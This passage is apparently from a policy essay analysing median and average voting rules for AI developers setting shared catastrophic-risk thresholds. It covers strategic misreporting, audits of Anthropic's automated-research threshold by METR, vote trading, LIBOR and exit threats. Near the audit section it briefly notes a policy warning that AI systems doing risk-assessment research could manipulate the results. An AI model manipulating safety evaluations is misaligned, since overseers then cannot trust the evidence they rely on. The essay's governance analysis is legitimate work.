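Suppose the status quo for X, Y and Z is zero on every threshold. Each developer's ideal then has a median value of −0.41, because the other two developers' ideals are further from it than from the status quo. The equal compromise has a median value of 0.18. Setting cyber and biology at half a unit each and research at zero gives the highest possible median value, 0.29. The compromise gap is therefore about 0.71.

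Under this package, X and Y gain while Z ends up 1.22 from its ideal, worse off than under the status quo. Three such deals have the same median value, so the order of proposals or a tie-breaking rule would decide which developer loses. The equal compromise would win if the rule required all three developers to gain.

The procedure also gives a weaker guarantee of honesty. On a single line, honest voting is a member's best strategy in each round, but with two or more dimensions and distance measured in a straight line, a member can sometimes gain by lying. Shapiro and Talmon prove only that for every lie there is some situation in which honesty would have done better.

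The ordinary average also meets that standard. If everyone else's report equals a developer's ideal, the developer gets exactly what it wants by reporting honestly, and any lie moves the average away from that ideal. Sealing the votes makes it harder for a developer to work out which lie would help it, but AI developers publish enough about their positions for rivals to make informed guesses.

### One index of expected harm

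Developers could instead convert every risk into expected harm and vote on one cap for the total. The running example already does something like this, since its cap on the yearly probability of catastrophe covers every cause, and the definition of "catastrophe" determines which harms count as equivalent.

This gives the developers a single scale, but they have to agree on the weights. Anterola and colleagues measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, partly to avoid a disputed conversion. California law treats either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, as catastrophic. If we read the figures for deaths and damage as an exchange rate, one death is worth $20 million. A lower value can reverse which of two models counts as more dangerous:

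| | Expected cyber damage | Expected deaths | Total at $20 million per death | Total at $5 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | $3 billion | 20 | $3.4 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Model Q | $0.5 billion | 200 | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

If a death counts as $20 million, a developer that wants to allow P and forbid Q can vote for a cap of $4 billion. No cap would do this at $5 million per death, because a cap below $1.5 billion forbids both models, a cap between $1.5 billion and $3.1 billion allows only Q, and a higher cap allows both. The developer may like the middle range least, which gives it the same reason to lie as a developer whose rival has a safer model.

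So developers that reject the weights may not have single-peaked preferences over the total. The developers could also vote on the value of a death, but the cap each one wants would then depend on the result of that vote. That brings back the interaction between limits that the index was meant to remove.

A cap on the total would also let a developer use its whole allowance on biological risk. Separate ceilings could prevent this, but the developers would have to choose those too. The total would depend heavily on the biological estimates, which have the least evidence behind them and which a developer could distort by concealing test results.

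Automated research is even harder to include. Anterola and colleagues measure it by the speed of progress because they found no feasible way to model the harm it might cause. An index limited to cyber and biological harm would therefore omit automated research, even though it could increase both, and the developers would still need a separate limit for it.

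## What a developer can still misreport

The median rule removes only a developer's reason to lie about its ideal threshold. Developers also decide which test results to share, how to describe their own models, how their votes will look to outsiders and what deals to make with one another. They can mislead in all these ways while still voting honestly in the theorem's sense. They can also register affiliates as extra voters or bluff about leaving the agreement.

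### Evidence that would change the others' votes

Suppose the five developers vote on a capability limit, measured in points on an invented index. They believe each point adds 1 in 1,000,000 to the yearly probability of catastrophe. C tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000, so it wants a limit of 100 points. One developer then runs a private test and learns that each point is ten times as dangerous as everyone thought. If the others knew this, all five would want limits one-tenth as high, and the median would fall from 100 points to 10.

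Whether they find out depends on who ran the test:

| Developer that knows | Ideal limit, given the test | Median if it stays silent | Median if it tells the others | Better for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | Telling |
| B | 1 | 100 | 10 | Telling |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| D | 100 | 100 | 10 | Silence |
| E | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | Silence |

If D ran the test, it votes for 100 points, which is what it wants given what it knows. C doesn't know the result, so it also votes for 100. D gets its ideal limit, and the real risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times what C would accept, even though nobody cast a false vote. If the evidence is reassuring instead, A and B gain by withholding it.

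This is a case of interdependent values. The proof for the median assumes that each developer knows its own ideal limit, but here C's ideal limit depends on something only D knows.

Interdependent values can also distort the votes of developers that aren't hiding anything. D's vote decides the result only if two of the other four vote for laxer limits than D does. E probably will, but the second would have to be A, B or C, and a strict developer would vote that way mainly if it had reassuring evidence. D should therefore assume that another developer has such evidence and vote for a laxer limit than its own evidence supports. By the same reasoning, A should vote for a stricter one. Each developer's best vote now depends on guesses about the others, which the median rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

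Averaging can do better in this situation. Suppose three developers have the same risk tolerance and differ only in their test results, which point to limits of 100, 200 and 600. If the tests are equally reliable and the best estimate is the average of these limits, all three want a limit of 300. Averaging honest reports gives 300, so nobody has a reason to lie, while the median gives 200. Grüner and Kiel (2004), in *Collective decisions with interdependent valuations*, compare the two rules when each voter's ideal depends partly on the others' information, and find that the median works better when this dependence is weak and the average when it is strong. AI developers also differ in risk tolerance, which would bring back the incentive to exaggerate under an average.

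A cleverer rule would probably not solve the problem. In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn, Moldovanu and colleagues (2006) use a standard slightly weaker than strategy-proofness, under which honesty only has to be each voter's best choice when the others are honest too, whatever their private information turns out to be. They prove that if values are interdependent and each voter's private information has more than one dimension, the only rules that meet this standard without using chance, even with payments, are generally those that always choose the same option regardless of the reports.

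A developer's private information has at least two dimensions here, its risk tolerance and its evidence about danger. "Generally" allows for exceptions, and the one that makes the median rule possible is the case in which no developer's information matters to the others.

### Sharing the evidence before the vote

If the developers pool their evidence before they vote, only their risk tolerances stay private, and the median rule again gives them reason to vote honestly. The difficulty is getting D to share its evidence.

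A duty to disclose test results would help if the others knew which tests D had run. They could then treat silence as a sign of the worst possible result, so any developer with a less alarming result would publish it to avoid that suspicion. This reasoning fails if D might not have run the test. The agreement could require developers to register tests in advance, but D could still run tests informally first and register only those whose results it expected to like. A disclosure duty also gives D a reason not to test for danger.

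Shared evaluations avoid misreporting of test results by having one outside body run the same tests on every developer's models. The body needs access to the most capable internal models and has to know what to look for. It would still miss what a developer learns from customers' behaviour or its own accidents.

The developers could vote on a cap on risk instead of a limit on capability. In the earlier utility model, D's ideal cap is 1 in 1,000 however dangerous each point of capability turns out to be, so D's secret test result about that danger can't affect the vote. Evidence about how bad a catastrophe would be could still affect it. Someone also has to decide which models are under the cap, so D would have a reason to hide the same test result at that stage.

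### Whether a model has crossed the line

A developer that loses the vote can still falsely report that its model is within the limit. Anthropic's earlier safety policy created a similar temptation by committing the company to pause if it reached a capability threshold without the required safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, report that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, and that the company cited the problem when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

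The old policy also let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund argue that keeping the pause commitment and relying on this escape clause would have encouraged Anthropic to call the marginal risk of its models small even when it wasn't.

The new policy dropped the pause commitment. If Anthropic crosses its threshold for automated AI research, it must now pursue security and monitoring projects and publish reports for outside review. These consequences are milder than a pause, and in November 2026 Anthropic admitted a crossing. We can't tell from a single case whether the milder consequences led to the admission. But a shared threshold that blocked a release would make the consequences of admitting a crossing serious again.

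The months before that admission show how much discretion a developer has in describing its own position. The threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts it as met if the company observes or expects the doubling and automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of it.

In its May *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR wrote that the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff and left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

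In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE notes that the company was less confident of this than in its previous assessment. METR also read a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

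METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, supported Anthropic's conclusion that its July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted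 material.

At the start of the month, Anthropic had said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity.

On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the new wording, in which the company determined that it had met the threshold based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It had not observed the doubling in current models. In a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because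 one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

This doesn't show that Anthropic lied. The estimate was 1.97 and the threshold was 2, so "not yet" was defensible, though Brinsa reports that METR suggested calling the figure roughly 2 would have been more informative. It also doesn't show that Anthropic is less candid than its rivals, since much of this is public only because Anthropic let METR look.

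A developer with several defensible methods of measuring its model can mislead without inventing anything. Suppose the model is exactly at the threshold, and each of three independent methods is equally likely to put it too high or too low. If the developer reports only the lowest estimate, the model will appear below the threshold seven times out of eight. If everyone had agreed on one method beforehand, it would appear below the threshold only half the time.

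Understating risk can also affect the vote. Suppose D and E expect to understate their models' risk tenfold without being caught, and each cares only about the risk it can take itself. D can operate at its ideal of 1 in 1,000 under an official cap of 1 in 10,000, so it votes for 1 in 10,000. E votes for 1 in 1,000 for the same reason. The median is still 1 in 10,000, but only A, B and C comply with it. The theorem still holds because D and E are voting for the official caps they like best, even though their votes make them look more cautious than they are.

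### What an audit needs

In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough. Until then, it suggests auditors and standards bodies could do this under voluntary arrangements. METR is a candidate because it has already tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

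An auditor's value depends on what it can see and publish, and METR's terms with Anthropic varied considerably in the autumn of 2026. METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's research abilities on 1 September. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) followed in October, and the assessment of research acceleration came out in November.

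| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, all from Anthropic, plus a few tests by METR | Could review and edit it before METR signed off |
| Misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but made no redactions |
| Research acceleration, November | Internal data and staff interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the key evidence |

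By November METR had much more access, but readers still had to take its conclusions largely on trust. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

For a shared threshold, those readers include the other developers, who would be voting. Anthropic made the redactions to keep information from these competitors. An auditor could see everyone's evidence and tell the voters only which models are over the limit. This works if all the developers trust the auditor, including those that lose a product launch because of its verdict. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give legislators the evidence without the company's consent.

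Audits also need a trigger that the developer doesn't control. Anthropic has promised outside review of its reports once it crosses the automated research threshold, but Anthropic decides when that has happened. The agreement could instead require an audit every six months, or whenever a training run exceeds a set amount of computing power. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, which is another reason not to leave the decision to the developer.

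A threshold based on expectations is harder to audit than one based on measurements, because an auditor can rerun a test but can't easily check what a company's managers really expect. Dropping expectations from the rule would make it easier to verify but would delay the warning until the acceleration had happened.

A developer may also pass on false evidence without knowing it. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the results. In that case, even if a developer honestly hands over all its records, that might not be enough.

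### Votes cast for an audience

The theorem assumes that developers care only about the chosen threshold. If the votes are public, regulators, investors and employees will read them too.

Under the median rule, a developer can misreport its preferred cap to improve its image without changing the result. In the running example, E can vote for C's cap of 1 in 10,000 instead of its own 1 in 100, and the median stays at 1 in 10,000. D can do the same. Both then look as cautious as C. A could also vote for 1 in 10,000 to reassure investors that it isn't hostile to growth. The cap would be unchanged, but observers would learn almost nothing from the votes about how much risk each developer tolerates.

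A bigger reward for looking cautious could change the cap itself. If E votes for 1 in 100,000 while the others vote honestly, the median falls to 1 in 100,000. In the earlier utility model, this lowers E's utility by about 2.3 units, so E would do it only if the good publicity were worth more than that. But E may not know how the others will vote. If it expects its vote to tighten the cap this much with a one-in-ten chance, and otherwise to change nothing, publicity worth more than about 0.23 units is enough.

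A company facing lawsuits over safety might want to be seen voting for a strict cap, while one worried about a government hostile to any slowdown might want to be seen voting for a lax one.

A secret ballot keeps outsiders from learning how a developer voted, provided the developer can't prove it. If developers could prove their votes, regulators or investors could ask for the proof, and refusing would look suspicious. With only five voters, an anonymous list of votes would be easy to match to companies whose general positions are well known, so the organisers should publish only the result. Under the plain median, even the result reveals one developer's vote, and people would guess that it was C's.

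If only the result is public, outsiders can't check the count, so everyone has to trust whoever does the counting. Secrecy also prevents the public from holding companies responsible for how they voted on a risk that falls mostly on other people. Publishing the ballots after five years would give historians a record, but developers would know this when they voted, and some would still choose a vote that would look good once published.

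There is a case for keeping the votes secret while publishing the audits. People outside the companies have more use for accurate information about the models than for knowing which company wanted which cap, particularly if publishing the votes would lead companies to vote less honestly.

### Paying for votes

If D and E paid a stricter developer to help them loosen the cap, C would be the cheapest to persuade, because a small move away from C's ideal leaves it only slightly worse off.

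Suppose the utility units in the earlier model are worth the same amount of money to every developer. D and E ask C to vote for a cap of 1 in 3,700 instead of 1 in 10,000:

| Developer | Change in utility |
|---|---|
| C | −0.71 |
| D | +0.82 |
| E | +0.98 |

The median becomes 1 in 3,700, which is the best cap for C, D and E combined. D and E together gain 1.80 units, so they can compensate C and still gain. If the cap moved all the way to D's ideal of 1 in 1,000, C would lose 6.7 units, and D and E would gain only 3.6.

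The stricter developers could make a counteroffer. Under the deal, B would lose about 16 units and A about 169, far more than D and E would gain. If all five could bargain freely, the cap with the highest total utility would be about 1 in 222,000, much stricter than the median. Side payments would therefore let the strength of developers' preferences affect the cap, which it doesn't under the median rule. But A might not have the money, and A and B would each prefer the other to pay. The result would depend on wealth as well as concern, and the public would have no part in the bargaining.

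The chance of being paid also gives C a reason to lie. If C votes honestly, it gets the cap it wants. But if it expects an offer from D and E, it can pretend to want a cap of 1 in 30,000 and ask for more money to accept a looser one.

Secret ballots discourage vote buying in ordinary elections because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. They offer less protection here, because D could promise to pay C if the cap comes out at 1 in 3,700 or laxer, which D can check without seeing C's ballot. The agreement could ban payments linked to the vote and require developers to disclose their contracts with one another to an auditor. The auditor would have to distinguish a bribe from an ordinary discount on computing power, which might be impossible if the companies already do a lot of business together.

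### Trading votes over time

Developers can also pay with votes. Suppose X, Y and Z vote each year on a cyber limit and a biological limit, both on a scale from 0 (strictest) to 10 (laxest), and judge each pair of limits by its straight-line distance from their ideal. If they vote honestly, both limits are 5. Y and Z can do better by making a deal in which Y votes for 6 on cyber and Z votes for 6 on biology:

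| Developer | Ideal cyber limit | Ideal biological limit | Distance if all are honest | Distance under the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 4.24 | 5.66 |
| Y | 5 | 8 | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| Z | 8 | 5 | 3.00 | 2.24 |

Both limits rise to 6. The median still protects against coalitions in each vote taken alone. Y loses on cyber and would refuse to help Z if that were the only vote. But Z helps Y in return on biology, which leaves both of them better off overall and X worse off.

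Y could break the deal by voting for 5 on cyber while Z keeps its promise. This would bring the result 0.24 closer to Y's ideal that year. If Z then stopped cooperating, Y would be 0.76 worse off every year afterwards. Y therefore benefits from keeping the deal if it gives each year at least about a quarter of the weight it gives the year before. If the developers knew which vote would be the last, neither would have a reason to keep its promise in that vote. They might then break their promises in the vote before it too, and so on back to the first.

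Voting less often would leave developers less to trade, but evidence about AI changes quickly, and a threshold fixed for five years could soon be badly out of date. Requiring a larger majority to loosen a limit is more practical. If loosening needed all three votes, X's ideal of 2 would decide both limits, and Y and Z could not change that without also making a deal with X. This assumes that the strictest developer is unwilling to trade. The larger majority rule would also make deals to tighten the limits easier, since they would need fewer partners.

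## How people vote under median and average rules

People may vote dishonestly even under a strategy-proof rule, because many lies don't hurt the voter and some voters may not see why honesty is safe. In laboratory experiments, people vote more honestly under the median than under the average, but many still misreport what they want.

### The median, the average and a rule in between

In *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) had 135 students at the University of Cyprus vote in groups of five on a number from 1 to 100. Each student had a different ideal number and earned 100 points minus the distance between that ideal and the group's result. Students could see one another's ideals and watch the votes change during each round, which lasted 21 to 25 seconds. Nearly all played 80 rounds.

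A third of the students used the average and a third used the median. The rest used a trimmed average, which drops the highest and lowest votes and averages the other three.

Trimming the most extreme reports before averaging doesn't stop exaggeration. In the running example, dropping A's and E's reports and averaging the other three gives a cap of about 1 in 2,700. D can move the result to its ideal of 1 in 1,000 by reporting about 1 in 350, which the rule keeps because it is still stricter than E's report. Louis and colleagues prove that if groups of voters can coordinate, every voter except possibly one will vote for an end of the scale, unless the rule trims everything but the median.

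The experiment gave these average distances, in points on the 100-point scale:

| Rule | Votes from voters' ideals | Middle voters' votes from their ideals | Result from the strategic prediction | Result from the honest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 20.3 | 17.0 | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| Trimmed average | 19.5 | 14.3 | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| Median | 12.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Trimming didn't significantly change how honest the votes were overall, while the median brought them more than a third closer to the voters' ideals. But the two students in each group with the most extreme ideals exaggerated about as much under the median (18.6 points) as under the average (18.7 points). This did little harm under the median, because moving a vote further out on the same side of the median doesn't change it.

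If the 100-point scale covered the four powers of ten between A's ideal and E's, an error of 2.3 points would change the cap by a factor of about 1.2, and an error of 8.5 points would change it by a factor of about 2.2.

*Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting* (Marchese and Montefiori, 2011) reports an earlier experiment that found less exaggeration under the average rule. The results fell between what honest votes would have produced and what the theory predicts for strategic voters.

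### Why people lie when lying cannot help

In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) counted how many votes were exactly honest. Their 120 participants, mostly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, voted in groups of five on how to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups used the average of the votes. The others used the median for each project, with the three medians scaled to add up to 100.

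Under the median, 19% of votes matched the voter's ideal exactly, compared with 6% under the average. The group's result exactly matched what honest voting would have given in 14% of group votes under the median and in none under the average. Even with practice, the share of honest votes under the median was lower in the last round than in the first.

Because of the scaling, this rule isn't fully strategy-proof. In two of the four sets of ideals in the experiment, one of the five voters could have gained by lying. But none of the participants in that position found the profitable lie, so such lies can't explain the low share of honest votes.

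Most of the dishonest votes would have left the voter no worse off if everyone else had been honest, so they weren't obvious mistakes. They made up more than 40% of all votes under the median rule.

The participants seem to have partly understood that honesty matters most for the voter in the middle. When they could see everyone's ideals, those in the middle voted honestly 42% of the time and the others 19%. Some participants wrote in a questionnaire that when ideals were hidden, they had tried to irritate the others.

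Under the median rule, a false vote that is harmless on its own can do harm if many people vote the same way. In *Voting over Resource Allocation*, Rollmann gives the example of a volleyball team with €100 for balls and jerseys. Its three members want to spend €25, €40 and €65 on balls. If all three vote to spend nothing on balls, the result is zero, and none of them can change it alone. Puppe and Rollmann found little sign of such outcomes. When voters could see one another's ideals, 97% of the median results gave every project an amount between the lowest and highest that anyone wanted for it.

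This could be a bigger problem for AI developers that vote with an audience in mind. If all five expected 1 in 1,000,000 to win and, to look responsible, voted for it, it would win even though only A wants it.

### Honesty when little is at stake

People may also vote honestly under a rule that rewards lying. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations. A Field Experiment*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) invited 510 students, in groups of 17, to vote on how to divide real donations of €100 between a campus bicycle workshop and garden. Some groups used the average vote and others the median. Of the students invited, 140 voted.

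The votes didn't differ significantly between the median and average rules. Only 5 of the 74 people who voted under the average rule said they had misreported their preference. The voters received no money themselves, and most overestimated how much their own vote would change the result. Their honesty probably had more to do with the low stakes than with the voting rule.

Trimming, or discarding extreme votes, looks more effective in professional panels than in the Cyprus experiment. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied 29,383 evaluations by experts from different countries, who sometimes judged their compatriots. The experts gave compatriots significantly higher scores when every vote counted. When the panel discarded extreme votes, this favouritism was generally insignificant.

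The difference may be that the students in Cyprus were paid only for getting a result near their ideal, while a professional judge also has a reputation for fairness to protect. A developer deciding how much risk to allow has both kinds of motive, but has far more at stake commercially than a judge does.

### Making honesty obvious

In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, for rules that people may find hard to understand. When a voter has to choose between honesty and a lie under a rule that meets this standard, the worst result that could follow from honesty is at least as good for the voter as the best that could follow from the lie. The voter then doesn't need to think through what the others might do.

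Li's main example compares two auctions. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, but many people don't see why. If the price instead rises until only one bidder is left, bidders can follow the same strategy simply by staying in until the price reaches what the item is worth to them. In Li's experiments, people followed the best strategy more often in the rising-price auction.

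A sealed median vote doesn't meet this standard. E's honest vote for 1 in 100 could lead to a result of 1 in 1,000,000 if the other four all vote for that, while a false vote for 1 in 1,000,000 could lead to 1 in 100 if the others all vote for 1 in 100. E can see that honesty is safe only by comparing its two possible votes while holding the other four fixed.

Arribillaga, Massó and Alejandro Neme identified which median-type rules can meet Li's standard if the vote takes place in stages. The plain median can't meet it with three or more voters. Suppose there are only two caps, strict and lax, and the lax cap needs three of five votes. Either cap can still win whichever way the first developer votes, so neither vote is obviously better. The same is true if the lax cap needs four votes.

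Among the efficient rules that treat voters alike, those that pass the test are the same ones that resist extra votes from affiliates. These rules put all the phantom votes at a single point. If that point is at the strict end, the strictest vote wins, and a chair can start at 1 in 1,000,000 and ask whether any developer wants to stop there. If nobody does, the chair moves to the next-strictest cap and asks again.

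B can see that it should let the chair move on from 1 in 1,000,000. If B stops the process, it gets that cap for certain. If B lets it continue, the worst outcome is that A stops it at the same cap. Otherwise the chair reaches B's ideal, where B can stop the process.

If the starting point is 1 in 10,000 instead, the chair moves the threshold up or down from there only while every developer agrees. It is again obvious to developers that they should answer honestly, but the threshold will usually stay at the starting point. The developers would give up majority rule for a simpler decision, which seems a poor trade because these companies can pay someone to explain the median rule to them.

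### The manipulation of LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was for decades the benchmark interest rate for contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every business day, a panel of large banks estimated what it would cost them to borrow from other banks. As Louis and colleagues describe, the calculation discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest.

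Averaging only the middle submissions limits the effect of one extreme number, but a bank can still move the result, even with a submission that the calculation discards. Suppose 16 banks honestly submit rates from 3.01% to 3.16%, in steps of 0.01 percentage points. The middle eight run from 3.05% to 3.12%, and their average is 3.085%. If the bank at 3.12% submits 3.00% instead, the calculation discards that figure, but the middle eight now run from 3.04% to 3.11%, and their average falls to 3.075%. A bank that owes interest at this rate on $10 billion saves $250,000 over three months.

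Collusion makes the effect larger. If the four banks with the highest borrowing costs all submit 3.00%, the calculation discards all four false figures, but the average still falls to 3.045%. The same bank would save $1 million.

Banks had two main motives for manipulating LIBOR. Their traders held contracts whose value depended on the rate, so they asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's figures to raise or lower them. During the financial crisis, banks also understated their borrowing costs because a high published figure would suggest that other banks didn't trust them. Traders at different banks exchanged favours, and some rewarded brokers for influencing other banks' submissions. In June 2012, British and American authorities fined Barclays about £290 million, and penalties for other banks followed.

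Replacing the trimmed average with the median would not have solved the problem. In the example, the median also starts at 3.085%, then falls to 3.075% with one false submission and to 3.045% with four.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. Under a median rule, voters have no reason to lie about which *result* they want, and a bank that profits from a low rate wants the lowest possible result. But banks were supposed to report their actual borrowing costs for LIBOR, and their preferred result gave them a reason to misstate those costs. Regulators eventually replaced LIBOR with benchmarks based mainly on actual transactions.

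When developers vote on how much risk to accept, they report what they want, so the median's guarantee can apply. If they used a median to combine their estimates of how dangerous a model is, they would be in the banks' position. D and a friendly company could both submit low estimates for D's model. An independent evaluation would be the closest equivalent to a record of transactions.

Even a vote on preferences would share some features with LIBOR. A few large companies would take part, with money at stake and business ties to one another. If their votes were public, each would have a reason to vote in a way that helped its image. But LIBOR banks submitted figures daily, while developers might vote once a year. With fewer votes, outsiders could examine each one more closely, although a developer would have more to gain from manipulating it.

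### What well-advised companies would do differently

Students in laboratory votes may misreport their preferences because they are confused, bored or annoyed with one another. Confusion should be a smaller problem among developers, who can ask an economist to check whether a lie could help and would have more time to decide than the students' 25 seconds.

Expertise would also help developers find profitable lies. None of the students in Karlsruhe found the profitable lie that the scaled median allowed, but a company with a lot at stake probably would. The banks on the LIBOR panel had plenty of expert advice and still reported dishonestly. Under an average or a trimmed average, we should expect developers to exaggerate at least as much as the students in Cyprus did.

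Under the median, the result depends mostly on whether the developer in the middle votes honestly and whether the others vote on their own side of the middle. The experiments are fairly encouraging, since middle voters in Cyprus voted only 2.8 points from their ideals on average. But those students knew they were in the middle. Developer C might not know that, and it might also have a reason to care how its vote looks.

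Each student had one ideal number, but a developer is a company, and its safety staff and sales staff may want different caps. At the banks, traders pressured the people who made the submissions. A developer's employees could similarly pressure whoever casts its vote, and the theorem doesn't determine whose preferences an honest vote should represent.

Developers could test some of this cheaply before a real vote. An outside organiser could assign an invented ideal threshold to each person who would cast a vote, pay them more the closer the result came to it, and compare secret ballots with public ones. This would show whether they understood the rule and how much voting in public affected their choices. It would reveal less about how they would vote with a product launch at stake.

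## When a developer can leave

The median rule's guarantee assumes that the result binds every developer. Nobody can currently force an AI developer to stay in a voluntary agreement. If developers can leave, they have to consider which caps would make a rival leave, and they can vote for caps they don't intend to obey.

### Not voting, not signing and leaving later

A developer that doesn't vote may still have to obey the result. Under the median rule, it can't gain by abstaining, as long as the developers have agreed how to break ties. Suppose ties go to the stricter report in the running example. If E abstains, the cap tightens from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. If A abstains, the cap stays the same.

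Voters may still stay away if voting is a burden and they can't change the result. Müller and Puppe (2023), in *Strategy-proofness implies minimal participation under single-peakedness*, study strategy-proof rules that treat voters alike and always respond when everyone's ideal moves in the same direction. They prove that if voting is even slightly burdensome and voters know one another's ideals, only one voter takes part in equilibrium, the one with the lowest or the highest ideal.

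If ties go to the stricter report, that voter is A. Once A has voted, a vote from one other developer doesn't change the cap, because A's report is still the stricter of the two. But D and E could loosen the cap to 1 in 1,000 if they both voted. Developers can talk to one another, and voting takes almost no effort compared with what is at stake, so they would probably all vote. Müller and Puppe also show that breaking ties at random can restore full participation.

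A developer that votes and then refuses to accept the result is a bigger problem, because its vote helps to set a cap that applies only to others. A developer could also accept the cap and leave a year later, when it has a model that exceeds the cap. *On two basic properties of equilibria of voting with exit* (Berga, Bergantiños and colleagues, 2008) models this kind of decision in two stages. Members first vote, and once they learn the result, they decide whether to stay. When they vote, they therefore have to consider who will remain as well as which option will win.

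### A strict developer votes for a laxer cap

Suppose E's exit point, the strictest shared threshold it will accept before leaving the agreement, is 1 in 3,000. If it leaves, it runs its models at a risk of 1 in 100 a year. Suppose also that the overall risk depends only on the least careful developer.

If all five developers vote for the cap they would like best if everyone obeyed it, the median is 1 in 10,000. E leaves, and the overall risk is 1 in 100. But if A votes for 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 1,000,000, the votes from strictest to laxest are 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 3,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The median is now 1 in 3,000 and E stays, so by A's own measure the world is thirty times safer than if A had voted honestly.

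B or C could achieve the same result with the same vote. The three don't need to coordinate, because the median is still 1 in 3,000 if two or all of them vote for it, but they need to know E's exit point. If E's real limit is 1 in 2,000, it will still leave under a cap of 1 in 3,000.

### A lax developer votes for a strict cap

E may benefit from a cap it doesn't obey, since a rival that has to hold back a model loses customers to E. Suppose the other four vote honestly and E votes for 1 in 1,000,000, which makes it look as cautious as A to anyone reading the ballots. The median tightens from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and E leaves. E would also have left if it had voted honestly, but now its rivals have to meet a limit ten times stricter.

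In this case, E likes the announced cap less as it gets stricter, as long as E stays in the agreement. Once outside, E prefers stricter caps because only its rivals have to obey them. E's exit point is 1 in 3,000, so that is the cap it likes least.

That is also the cap A is trying to get, so each has a reason to counter the other's false vote:

| Votes that differ from the honest ones | Median | E's decision | Overall risk |
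|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | Leaves | 1 in 100 |
| A votes 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Stays | 1 in 3,000 |
| E votes 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Leaves | 1 in 100 |
| A votes 1 in 3,000, E votes 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Leaves | 1 in 100 |
| A and B vote 1 in 3,000, E votes 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Stays | 1 in 3,000 |

A alone can keep E from leaving if E votes honestly, but needs help from B or C if E votes for a strict cap. Each developer's best vote again depends on guesses about its rivals.

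### Bluffing about the exit point

E can also gain without casting a false vote. Each developer votes for its ideal cap, so the ballots don't show how strict a cap it would accept. The other developers have to rely on what E tells them about its limit, and E has a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose E says it will leave if the cap is stricter than 1 in 1,000, although its real exit point is 1 in 3,000. If A believes this, it votes for 1 in 1,000, which becomes the median. E gets a cap three times laxer than the one it would have accepted.

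The bluff doesn't have to be very convincing. If A votes for 1 in 3,000, the risk is 1 in 100 if E was telling the truth and leaves, and 1 in 3,000 if E was bluffing. If A gives in and votes for 1 in 1,000, the risk is 1 in 1,000 either way. To minimise the expected risk, A should give in whenever it thinks there is more than about a 7% chance that E means what it says.

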